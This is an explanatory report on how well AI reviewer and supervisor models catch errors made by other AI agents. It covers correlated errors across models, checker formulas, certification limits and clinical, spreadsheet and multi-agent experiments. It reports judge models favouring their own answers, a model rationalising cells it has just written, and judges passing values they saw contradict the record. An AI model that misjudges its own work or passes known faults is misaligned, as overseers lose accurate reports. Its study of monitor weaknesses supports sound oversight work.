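These votes come from a probability model, not from language models. It assumes that the workers are equally skilled, that every check costs the same, and that the workers err independently apart from the shared bad evidence. Agents built on one language model may also share habits of reasoning, which would make them agree on wrong answers even when the evidence is sound. The percentages therefore don't predict how any particular team would perform, but the reversal shows that a company cannot treat agreement as proof without knowing why its agents agree.

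### Checking every step of a chain

Agents often work through many steps, and an error in an early one can spoil everything that follows. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ. Ten steps at 95% give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, extends this to a checker that reviews each step and tries to repair whatever it flags. The chance that a step is right after the check is:

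p' = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Here c is the catch rate, and r is the fix rate, the share of flagged errors that the repair fixes. The false-alarm rate is f, and b is the breakage rate, the share of false alarms in which the "correction" introduces an error. The first half of the formula covers correct steps that survive the check, and the second half covers errors that the checker catches and repairs. The whole chain now succeeds with probability (p')ⁿ.

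On spreadsheet tasks, Dastidar measured a catch rate of c = 0.2 and a repair rate of r = 0.75 for his own company's product, with no false alarms. Those rates are for whole tasks, but they can illustrate single steps. If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.95, the checker raises that to p' = 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.9575, and a ten-step chain succeeds about 65% of the time instead of 60%. With a catch rate of 0.9 and the same r, p' is 0.98375 and the chain succeeds about 85% of the time.

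Checking makes the result worse when it spoils correct steps more often than it repairs wrong ones, which happens when pfb is greater than (1 − p)cr. Suppose the weaker checker flags 10% of correct steps and spoils a fifth of those. Then p' falls to 0.9385, and the chain succeeds about 53% of the time, less often than with no checker.

A checker that helps a weak agent can harm a strong one, because a strong agent makes fewer errors for it to repair and produces more correct work for it to spoil. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the weaker checker does net harm at p = 0.95 only if it spoils more than about 39% of the correct steps it flags. At p = 0.99, spoiling 8% of them is enough. A company that upgrades its worker agents but keeps the old checker should therefore retest the two together.

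The formula counts a step as failed if the checker flags it but cannot repair it. For a payment, though, holding the transfer may prevent the loss, so a checker that repairs nothing can still be useful. The formula also assumes that steps fail independently. A false record at step one breaks that assumption, because later steps use that record and the checker may accept it each time.

### Why rare errors are hard to certify

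All of these calculations need a miss rate. Suppose a company tests a reviewer model on 300 known errors and it catches every one. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would get a perfect score with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, which is about 5%. The test therefore rules out miss rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower ones. In general, n trials without a miss put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 3/n. To show that a reviewer misses no more than one error in 10,000, the company would need to test it on about 30,000 known errors without a miss.

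Only errors count as trials. At an error rate of 5%, someone would have to establish the truth about roughly 6,000 decisions to find 300 errors. If one payment in 10,000 goes to a criminal, the company would have to go through about three million payments to find 300 cases. It can plant errors instead, but only of kinds that somebody has thought of. Ten variations on each of 30 invoices may also provide little more evidence than 30 trials would, and 30 trials without a miss are still consistent with a miss rate of almost 10%.

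A miss rate also gives every error the same weight. If there are 999 errors that would cost €100 each and one fraudulent invoice for €48,000, a reviewer that misses only the invoice has a miss rate of 0.1% but lets through almost a third of the money at risk.

A company cannot avoid huge tests by certifying two checkers separately and multiplying their miss rates, because the checkers may not fail independently. Two checkers that each miss 1% of errors would both miss one error in 10,000 if their misses were independent, but about 11 in 10,000 if their misses had a correlation of only 0.1. A joint test on 300 errors would probably show no double misses in either case, so the company could not use it to tell which figure applies. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA about software on which lives depend. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software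 Reliability* concludes that, at very low failure rates, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

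## Comparisons of the mistakes different models make

To use these formulas, a company needs to know how often its models make the same mistakes. Researchers estimate this by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used data from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. The leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford University's Helm supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions.

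### The same wrong answer

When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different developers, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture, the underlying design of the network, added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. In the regression, this agreement also rises by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on Helm if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. A company that buys its reviewer model from a different vendor therefore removes only a small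 part of the overlap, and if it chooses two of the most accurate models, the added overlap may outweigh that reduction.

Models from different vendors can also closely resemble each other. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

The 60% figure leaves out every question that the second model got right, so it overstates the chance that the second model repeats the first one's error. If the second model correctly answers half of the questions the first one got wrong and gives the same wrong answer to 60% of the rest, it repeats 30% of the first model's errors.

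Shared mistakes also weaken majority votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, although with 15 models some of these answers may have been lucky guesses.

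### A measure that corrects for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree.

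Suppose two models answer ten questions with four options each, and each gets seven right.

| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Right | Right |
| 7 | Right | Wrong |
| 8 and 9 | Wrong | Wrong, with the same answers as A |
| 10 | Wrong | Right |

The two models give the same answer to eight of the ten questions, so observed agreement is 0.8. If their answers were independent, both would be right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both would be wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. When both were wrong, they would pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time, which adds 0.03 to the chance of agreement. Chance agreement is therefore 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, and the similarity is (0.8 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. If the models had chosen different wrong answers to questions 8 and 9, the similarity would fall to about 0.17.

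Two models that each get nine of ten questions right but fail on different ones also agree on eight of the ten. That is slightly below the chance agreement of about 0.81, so their similarity is −0.07. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to each option instead of right and wrong, so a model that barely prefers an answer counts differently from one that is almost certain of it.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the rise was steeper among models trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues found the same trend, but part of their data came from the same leaderboard, so the two results are not fully independent. Neither study establishes why similarity rises with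 accuracy.

One possible reason is that some wrong options are more tempting than others. The formula for chance agreement treats all wrong options as equally likely, so two models that choose the same tempting option count as similar even if they have nothing else in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how tempting each wrong answer was from the answers of the other models in their set of 38. Across ten benchmarks, models still agreed on wrong answers more than this stricter baseline predicts.

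They also tested whether models that write alike tend to make the same mistakes. They collected answers to separate, open-ended prompts and measured the similarity of two models' texts by compressing them together, since shared patterns make the combined file smaller. Excess agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.17 among the pairs with the most similar texts and 0.09 among those with the least similar, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. Comparing texts this way could help a company shortlist reviewer models, but the relationship is too weak to replace a test on the company's own cases.

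### Do models favour their own answers?

Overlap in models' mistakes does more harm when one model marks another's work. Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions in their own words, and nine judge models marked the answers right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Part of this pattern arises because good models tend to resemble good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and marks fell from an average of 0.84 to between 0.35 and 0.65, but remained statistically significant for every judge.

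Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own writing higher than other models' writing. This may be bias, or the model may be right because its answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates the two explanations using tasks with checkable answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. It examines cases where only one of two answers was right, the judge's own or another model's. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

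Both figures can be true because the model was rarely wrong. But a reviewer's job is to catch wrong answers, so the 86% matters more here. Judges that reasoned at length before giving a verdict made this mistake less often.

Even the 86% does not prove favouritism, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may accept any plausible wrong answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers, on average, a 35% chance of being the better one, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B favoured its own wrong answers less than those of other models. About half of the earlier findings the paper re-examined remained statistically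 significant under this test.

Some self-preference remains even when answer quality is accounted for. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes isolating it by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with independent judgments of the same answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a similar comparison for medical answers, in which every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges must have responded mainly to something in the answers themselves.

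Switching to a different reviewer model deals with self-preference in the strict sense, but it does not help with questions that are too hard for both models. For example, if neither model treats a sudden change of bank details as a warning sign, the reviewer will approve the fraudulent invoice whichever model prepared the payment.

### Overlap among models released in 2026

Most of the models in these studies are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three newer ones from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model picked the better of two responses in 400 cases with a reference answer. They were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, the formula for correlated misses implies that one model would repeat about 60% of another's errors.

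Using models from different companies did not help much in that test. Among the six leading models tested, the correlation averaged 0.42 for judges from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models from Google. On 300 other cases about safety, a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 68% of the time, below their individual average of 71%.

Leading models shared far fewer errors with five small open models, with an average correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right only 66% of the time. Those figures imply that a small model would disagree with a little over half of a leading model's wrong verdicts and about a third of its right ones, and someone would have to sort through all those disagreements.

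Mistakes in the reference answers could explain part of the 0.56 correlation. Each of the three judges made about 32 errors in the 400 cases. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and all three judges chose correctly in those cases, 12 of each judge's 32 errors would be correct answers marked wrong, and all three judges would share them. Hossain and colleagues found that random changes to the reference answers barely affected the correlation, but they ran that check on the small models, which make many more real errors.

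In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked whether different kinds of AI judge make different mistakes when marking work against a rubric, or list of criteria. They compared language models that reason before giving a mark with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return only a probability for each permitted mark. The judges marked 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, from collections that people had already rated.

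Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven collections with graded scales, 84 in all. Three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) then judged each item, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96%) repeated Jev's wrong mark. If the models' errors were independent, about 50% would have done so, given how often each model gave that mark elsewhere. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

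In this test, sending a language model only the cases on which a cheap judge was unsure saved money, but it raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers used hindsight to set the threshold for passing a case on. The cheap judge did not pass on the cases on which it was confident but wrong, and the language models would mostly have got those wrong too.

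On the collections with several raters, some of Jev's 72 most confident errors may be matters of opinion, because 62 of them concerned items on which the raters disagreed. The Decider is also less independent than its design suggests, because its training code uses an OpenAI model to label some of the examples. On essays by learners of English, the language models repeated the Decider's confident errors no more often than chance would predict, but they were still wrong every time, often by a wider margin than the Decider.

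*FinGREAT* (Mehra, Routledge and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these tests to office work. It had models search the management discussion in 300 annual reports, filed with the American securities regulator, for passages about 11 accounting relationships, such as a flow between cash and other assets. Claude Sonnet 5 picked out 14,802 passages and Gemma 4 31B, an open model, picked out 7,534, but only 5,602 matched. The two models named the same relationship for 82% of the matching passages. Differences this large suggest that one model could point out passages that another has left out. But the researchers had no complete list of the right passages, so the comparison does not show how often both models missed the same one. They also switched the models' reasoning off or set it as low as possible, which a company would probably not do for important work.

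### From test questions to business errors

Models' errors also overlap outside multiple-choice tests. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models that estimated quantities without answer options. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65 when the calculation limited the influence of extreme values, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

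Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers filling the same job, each of which used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, but an applicant whom one model underrates has much less chance of a fair assessment elsewhere than one would expect from the number of employers.

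In all these tests, the models answered the same question. Many business errors take a different form. If an agent's summary of a contract omits a cancellation fee, there is no wrong answer to compare, and a reviewer that sees only the summary has no sign that the fee is missing. A false entry in the supplier file can mislead every model that relies on it, even if the models come from different developers.

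Misread instructions are easier to test for, and the choice of model can make a large difference. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes tests on eligibility rules whose exceptions have their own exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected one applicant, a 59-year-old veteran, in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 accepted the applicant every time. A GPT-5.4 reviewer might have caught this error, which a second Claude model would have repeated. This is a single case, and the paper promotes its own rule-checking software as an alternative to language models.

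Reviewing is also a different task from answering. A model may spot an error it would have made itself when it checks finished work against a source, because checking can be easier than answering. Experiments that plant defects in finished work and have another model look for them are closer to a reviewer's task than comparisons of models' own answers.

To find out whether the overlap occurs in its own work, a company would need past cases in which someone checked the facts outside the agents' records, for example by phoning the supplier or recounting the stock. It could run its worker agent on these cases and give the errors to each candidate reviewer, along with the documents the reviewer would normally have. Following Roytburg and colleagues, it should also include another model's errors on the same cases. If a reviewer misses its own model's errors more often than the other model's, a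 different reviewer model may help. If it misses both equally often, the company probably needs better evidence or another kind of check.

The company would have to count omissions, false records and misread instructions separately, because a good result on one is weak evidence of good results on the others. With 100 errors of one kind and a miss rate of 40%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the test would detect only large differences between reviewers. The results can also go out of date quickly. In *Confidently Wrong*, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on one set of rules rose from 89.7% in March 2026 to 98.5% in April, although the model's name had not changed.

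## Experiments in which models review finished work

The 20% catch rate used in the chain calculation comes from an evaluation of Leni, an AI business analyst that edits spreadsheets and does other office work. Dastidar, who founded the company that sells Leni, published the evaluation in July 2026. It counts how many right and wrong results Leni's checker passed and flagged, which is more useful here than an overall score.

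### Recalculating a spreadsheet

The test used 400 tasks from a public benchmark, SpreadsheetBench Verified. They include writing formulas, filtering data and working across several sheets. A task counts as correct only if every cell in the answer area matches an expert's file.

Claude Opus 4.6 does the editing through a code library that stores formulas but does not compute them. The model can therefore write a formula without seeing its result. Leni's loop supplies the result:

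1. Claude edits the workbook and saves it.
2. LibreOffice, an ordinary spreadsheet program, recalculates all the formulas.
3. Separate code reads the recalculated values back from the file.
4. A small model, trained to check spreadsheet cells, compares those values with the task and flags discrepancies.
5. If there is a flag, Claude makes a correction and the small model checks again, for at most two rounds.

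The loop ran on 397 of the 400 tasks.

| | Correct results | Faulty results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the small model | 357 | 32 | 389 |
| Flagged by the small model | 0 | 8 (6 repaired, 2 not) | 8 |
| Total | 357 | 40 | 397 |

The small model caught 8 of 40 faulty results, a sample so small that the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. It raised no false alarms, which puts the false-alarm rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. But passing the check only slightly lowered the chance that a result was faulty, from 10.1% to 8.2%.

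The six repaired workbooks mostly had formulas that LibreOffice evaluated differently than Claude had assumed, or stored values that did not match their formulas. Recalculation is good at exposing such faults, but it can't expose a formula that adds the wrong column, because the total comes out the same every time. Dastidar has not yet classified the 32 missed errors, so nobody knows how many were of this kind. It is also hard to reconcile the table with the count of 26 tasks that went to a second round after Claude changed its output, since the small model flagged only eight.

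### Why the check added so little

Claude on its own scored 80.25% on the benchmark, and Leni scored 91.25%. Better instructions and the software around the model, including a step in which Claude validated its own work, accounted for 9.5 of the 11 percentage points between them. With those improvements, 41 of the 400 tasks were still wrong, and the loop corrected six of them, adding the other 1.5 points. Repairing the other two flagged workbooks would have added half a point, while catching and repairing all 32 missed errors would have added eight points, so Leni's main weakness was in finding errors.

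The 80.25% is a public leaderboard score for Claude with a three-line prompt. Dastidar did not rerun it, so the 9.5-point difference includes the effects of any other differences between the two set-ups. Dastidar advises against drawing conclusions from differences of less than about three points between runs. That warning applies less to the six rescues, because they are individual tasks within one run.

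In a separate run, Claude did the comparison in step 4 instead of the small model, and the number of rescues fell from six to two. Both checkers had the recalculated values, so having them was not enough by itself. Dastidar attributes the drop to a model's tendency to rationalise cells it has just written, which resembles the self-preference described above. But the small model had also been trained specifically for this job, on data that included three years of customers' office tasks. Leni did not test a third checker, such as a strong general model from another company, so it could not separate the effect of independence from that of training.

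The vendor also ran the swap only once, and the two checkers' scores differed by four tasks. If those were the only tasks on which the checkers differed, all four would favor the same checker by chance one time in eight. The vendor was testing its own product. It has published its task results but keeps the small model private, so outsiders can't repeat the swap.

### What the reviewer can see

Leni's checkers always had the recalculated values, so the test does not show how much that evidence helped. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) varied the evidence given to the checkers. The study started with 193 correct runs in which an agent or a script looked up patients and prepared orders in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of these runs, each with one planted error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory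 test. Six open models judged the faulty copies and the correct originals separately.

Ghafouri scores each judge by subtracting the share of correct originals it flags from the share of faulty copies it flags, because a judge could catch every fault by flagging everything. A score of 0 means the judge flags both equally often, and 1 means it flags every faulty copy and no correct originals. The table gives averages for the six judges, which all received the same instruction to check each step.

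| What the judges saw | False alarms on correct runs | Score when the error left the final answer unchanged | Score when the error changed the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 54% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus the agent's actions | 39% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| The same, plus the record system's responses | 7% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 6% | 0.81 | 0.59 |

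Across all errors, showing judges the record system's responses raised the score by 0.39. Without them, a judge could see the potassium level the agent reported but had no true value to compare it with. Also showing judges the agent's reasoning gave no further benefit and lowered the score for misreported values by 0.18. In some faulty copies, the reasoning cited the false value, which may have made it more believable.

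Even when they could see everything, the judges scored only 0.45 on misreported values. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 verdicts of "safe". In nine of them, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record but still passed it.

A majority vote of the six judges caught 87% of the planted errors, a set of fixed rules caught 71%, and the two together caught 97%. The rules caught every skipped laboratory test but no wrong medical codes, while the majority vote caught every wrong code. But Ghafouri had used the same rules to select the correct runs, so the study can't show how many false alarms the rules would add in a hospital.

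These catch rates are far higher than Leni's 20%, although both set-ups gave the checker outside evidence. Much of the difference probably comes from the kinds of error involved. Ghafouri planted errors in short tasks, and most of these errors contradicted the task or something in the record. The 40 faulty spreadsheets contained errors that a leading model had made and then missed when it checked its own work. A company that tests a reviewer only on planted errors may therefore overestimate how well it catches real ones.

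*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) also found that a reviewing model's accuracy depended on the evidence it saw, in this case at a simulated refund desk. If an agent skips the eligibility check but refunds the right amount, the customer receives the same reply as in a correct case. Four kinds of fault in the test left the reply unchanged in this way. When Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model, saw only the request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of each kind, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When it saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

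The model's results depended on its instructions as well as the evidence it saw. When it could see every step but was asked only about the reply, its score on the same faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. Even when it checked each step, it missed most of the promises that the agent had invented in its reply. It flagged one of the four invented sentences every time, but the other three only once in 42 cases.

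A smaller model in the same test, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 99% of faults but also flagged every correct run. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99%, so a buyer also needs to know the false-alarm rate.

### Facts that are missing

Outside evidence helps less when the error is an omission. AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation, often leave things out. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges notice omissions when they have the full transcript.

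Fox and colleagues built pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. Eight judge designs scored the flawed note below its correct twin in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission (guessing would give 50%). The researchers tried new wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt optimisation, but none of these detected omissions well enough to be usable. They suggest that a question like "is anything missing?" gives a model no text to check.

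The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. When a single prompt contained the whole procedure, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the correct notes. A version that checked each fact separately flagged 24.6% and 2.7% respectively, and it named the missing fact. A company could use the same procedure on the contract summary that omits a cancellation fee, by listing the terms of the contract first. But both versions missed more than 60% of the omissions, and they had particular trouble when a fact was missing from its proper place but mentioned elsewhere in the note, for example when the conclusion cited an examination that the note no longer recorded.

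### Agreement with experts and missed errors

In some medical studies, model judges agree closely with clinicians. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted AI answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and matched the physicians' classification 93.1% of the time. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82–0.93 on structured tasks such as extracting facts from documents, but 0.47–0.71 on diagnosis and safety. Physicians agreed with one another only slightly more on those questions (0.57–0.73), so some of the disagreement reflects cases without a settled answer.

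A model that reviews finished work can agree with experts on most documents and still miss most of the harmful errors. If 5% of documents contain a harmful error, a model that approves every document agrees with the expert 95% of the time but catches no errors. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) reports both agreement and the share of harmful errors caught, for letters to cancer patients at a German university hospital. Agreement was generally high, with a median of about 0.84 on a scale that corrects for chance, but the share of harmful errors caught ranged from 13% to 90%, depending on the model and the prompt. The combination that caught 90% had the lowest agreement with the experts, 0.52, probably because it raised many false alarms.

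Pakull and colleagues also worked out what would change if a model judge replaced the hospital's experts. The judge would miss 10.2% of the clinical errors and, when comparing two discharge summaries, would reverse the experts' choice 41.7% of the time. A hospital that used it to choose between two AI systems could easily buy the one its experts thought worse.

Model judges can also be too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) covers questions that lack the facts needed for a firm answer. On 50 items, all four model judges accepted more answers than the stricter of the clinicians did. There is less evidence from finance. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) introduces a set of financial documents containing expert-verified errors, and recent models had considerable difficulty finding the errors.

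### Review in a fresh session

A model that reviews its work in the same conversation can still see its earlier reasoning. In fresh-context review, a new session receives only the finished work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives a reason to expect this to help. It presented models with the same error either as part of their own answer or as text from outside, and most models corrected the outside version more often. On one set of mathematics problems, models used almost three times as many words that signal a correction, such as "But" or "However", when the error came from outside. Inserting such a word led models to correct their own errors too, so they already had the ability to do it.

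The benefit is less clear for longer documents. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then plant five errors in each, 150 in all. Song scored the reviews with F1, a measure that combines the share of planted errors found with the share of the reviewer's findings that were correct. Reviews in a fresh session averaged 28.6%. A single review in the original conversation averaged 27.1%, which was not significantly different. When Claude reviewed its work twice in the original conversation, the second review averaged 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh-session reviews.

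Song first reported a clear advantage over the single review, but withdrew the claim in a second version because the advantage came from the first of three runs. Song also excluded one run of same-conversation reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file and might not have been the model's own output. Another problem with the comparison is that the fresh session did not see the user's original request, which could help a reviewer by removing assumptions or hurt it by hiding what the user wanted.

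### A reviewer from another company

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) extended the experiment to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models from Google. It covers 900 review sessions, with each of ten arrangements run three times on each of the 30 artifacts. The 360 sessions in which Claude reviewed its own work came from the earlier experiment.

The main comparison uses two fresh-session reviews in each condition. Two reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 planted errors (42.7%), while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Both missed the other 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54, so their misses were correlated but far from identical.

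GPT-5.4 found more errors than Claude when each reviewed alone, so this gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. On the 29 artifacts with complete results, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, while the mixed pair found 82. The difference of 4.1 percentage points in favor of the mixed pair was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, −2.1 to 10.3). The mixed pair may be slightly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, or GPT-5.4 may account for the whole improvement.

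The 56.7% looks optimistic. It was the best result among the combinations of runs, which ranged from 44.7% to 56.7% for mixed pairs and from 30.0% to 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. The program that matched findings to the planted errors, partly by comparing keywords, could also count a finding as correct if it was on the right line but described the wrong problem. The program may also have undercounted Claude's correct findings, because the artifacts and the answer key were in Korean but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English.

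Song excluded 44 of the 900 sessions, including the 30 in the doubtful run and 14 in which another company's model failed to return a usable review. The main comparison doesn't depend on those sessions, but it relies on records of Claude's other reviews, which Song calls unverified because the raw output no longer exists. Both papers are single-author preprints without formal peer review, although an outside reader published comments on the first version of the October paper.

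The October results also varied with the type of work. Claude had the highest F1 on code (40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4). On the tutorials, all the reviewers from other companies did better than Claude. The cheapest of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than Claude overall. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only slightly, from 56.7% to 58.0%.

### Separating the four kinds of help

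It is easier to test whether a stronger judge does better than whether a different one does, because developers release the same model family in several sizes. In Ghafouri's experiment, the larger Qwen3 judge scored 0.81 and the smaller one 0.67, while the larger gpt-oss judge scored 0.77 and the smaller one 0.69. The larger gpt-oss model caught 96% of the errors, compared with 71% for the smaller one, but its false-alarm rate was 14% rather than 1%, so a hospital with few errors might prefer the smaller model.

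Specialist training and longer reasoning do not always make a model a better reviewer. MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma 3 adapted for medicine, scored 0.73, while the general version scored 0.81. MedGemma also missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while each of the other five judges caught all nine. In the patient letters that Pakull and colleagues tested, a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering caught 62% of the harmful errors, while the ordinary version with the same instructions caught 90%.

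The experiments differ in how well they separate one kind of help from another.

| Kind of help | Closest comparison | What else changed | Isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evidence | Ghafouri: the same judges, runs and instructions, with and without the record system's responses | Nothing apparent | Yes, for planted errors in a simulated system |
| Fresh context | Song: Claude in a new session and in the original conversation | Whether the reviewer saw the request | No; *Self-Correction Bench* isolates only whether the error appears as the model's own |
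| Different model | Song: GPT-5.4 in place of a second review by Claude | Skill as a reviewer, surrounding software and language of the reviews | No |
| Stronger model | Ghafouri: two sizes of the same model family | Any differences in training between the sizes | Mostly, for two families of open models |

A company with a limited budget should therefore start by connecting its reviewer to the records, recalculations or tests that could prove the work wrong. Giving the reviewer a fresh context costs so little that a company can do it without strong evidence that it helps.

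To separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a stronger one, researchers could extend the test proposed above for a company's own reviewers. GPT-5.4 would also write a set of documents, and both models would review both sets in fresh sessions.

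## Experiments on agent teams with a supervisor

Unlike the reviewers in those experiments, a supervisor agent also organises the work, so a supervised team can beat a single agent even if the supervisor never catches an error. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares teams with and without a supervisor on the same tasks, which gives some idea of what the supervisor adds.

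### Five ways to organise the agents

The researchers, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements on six benchmarks. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. One older Claude model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark.

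In the simplest arrangement, a single agent does the whole task. In an independent team, three agents work separately, and the final output is their answers joined without any comparison. In a decentralized team, three agents discuss the task over three rounds. A centralized team has a supervisor, and a hybrid team adds some direct contact between the workers.

The centralized team works in rounds:

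1. The supervisor receives the task and divides it among three workers.
2. Each worker reasons and uses tools for up to three turns, without contact with the other workers.
3. The workers report back, and the supervisor cross-checks their reasoning.
4. The supervisor either starts another round, up to a limit of five, or combines the findings into a final answer.

Every arrangement used the same tools and task instructions, and the researchers matched the reasoning budgets at an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. But these budgets don't seem to include all the work, since centralized teams averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and had about a third as many successes per token. Some of the teams' gains may therefore come from doing more work.

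### Large gains on one task, large losses on another

The table gives the share of tasks that each arrangement completed, averaged over the models. Three of the figures for independent teams are approximate because they come from rounded percentage changes.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Decentralized team | Team with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
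| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 33.2% | 28.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
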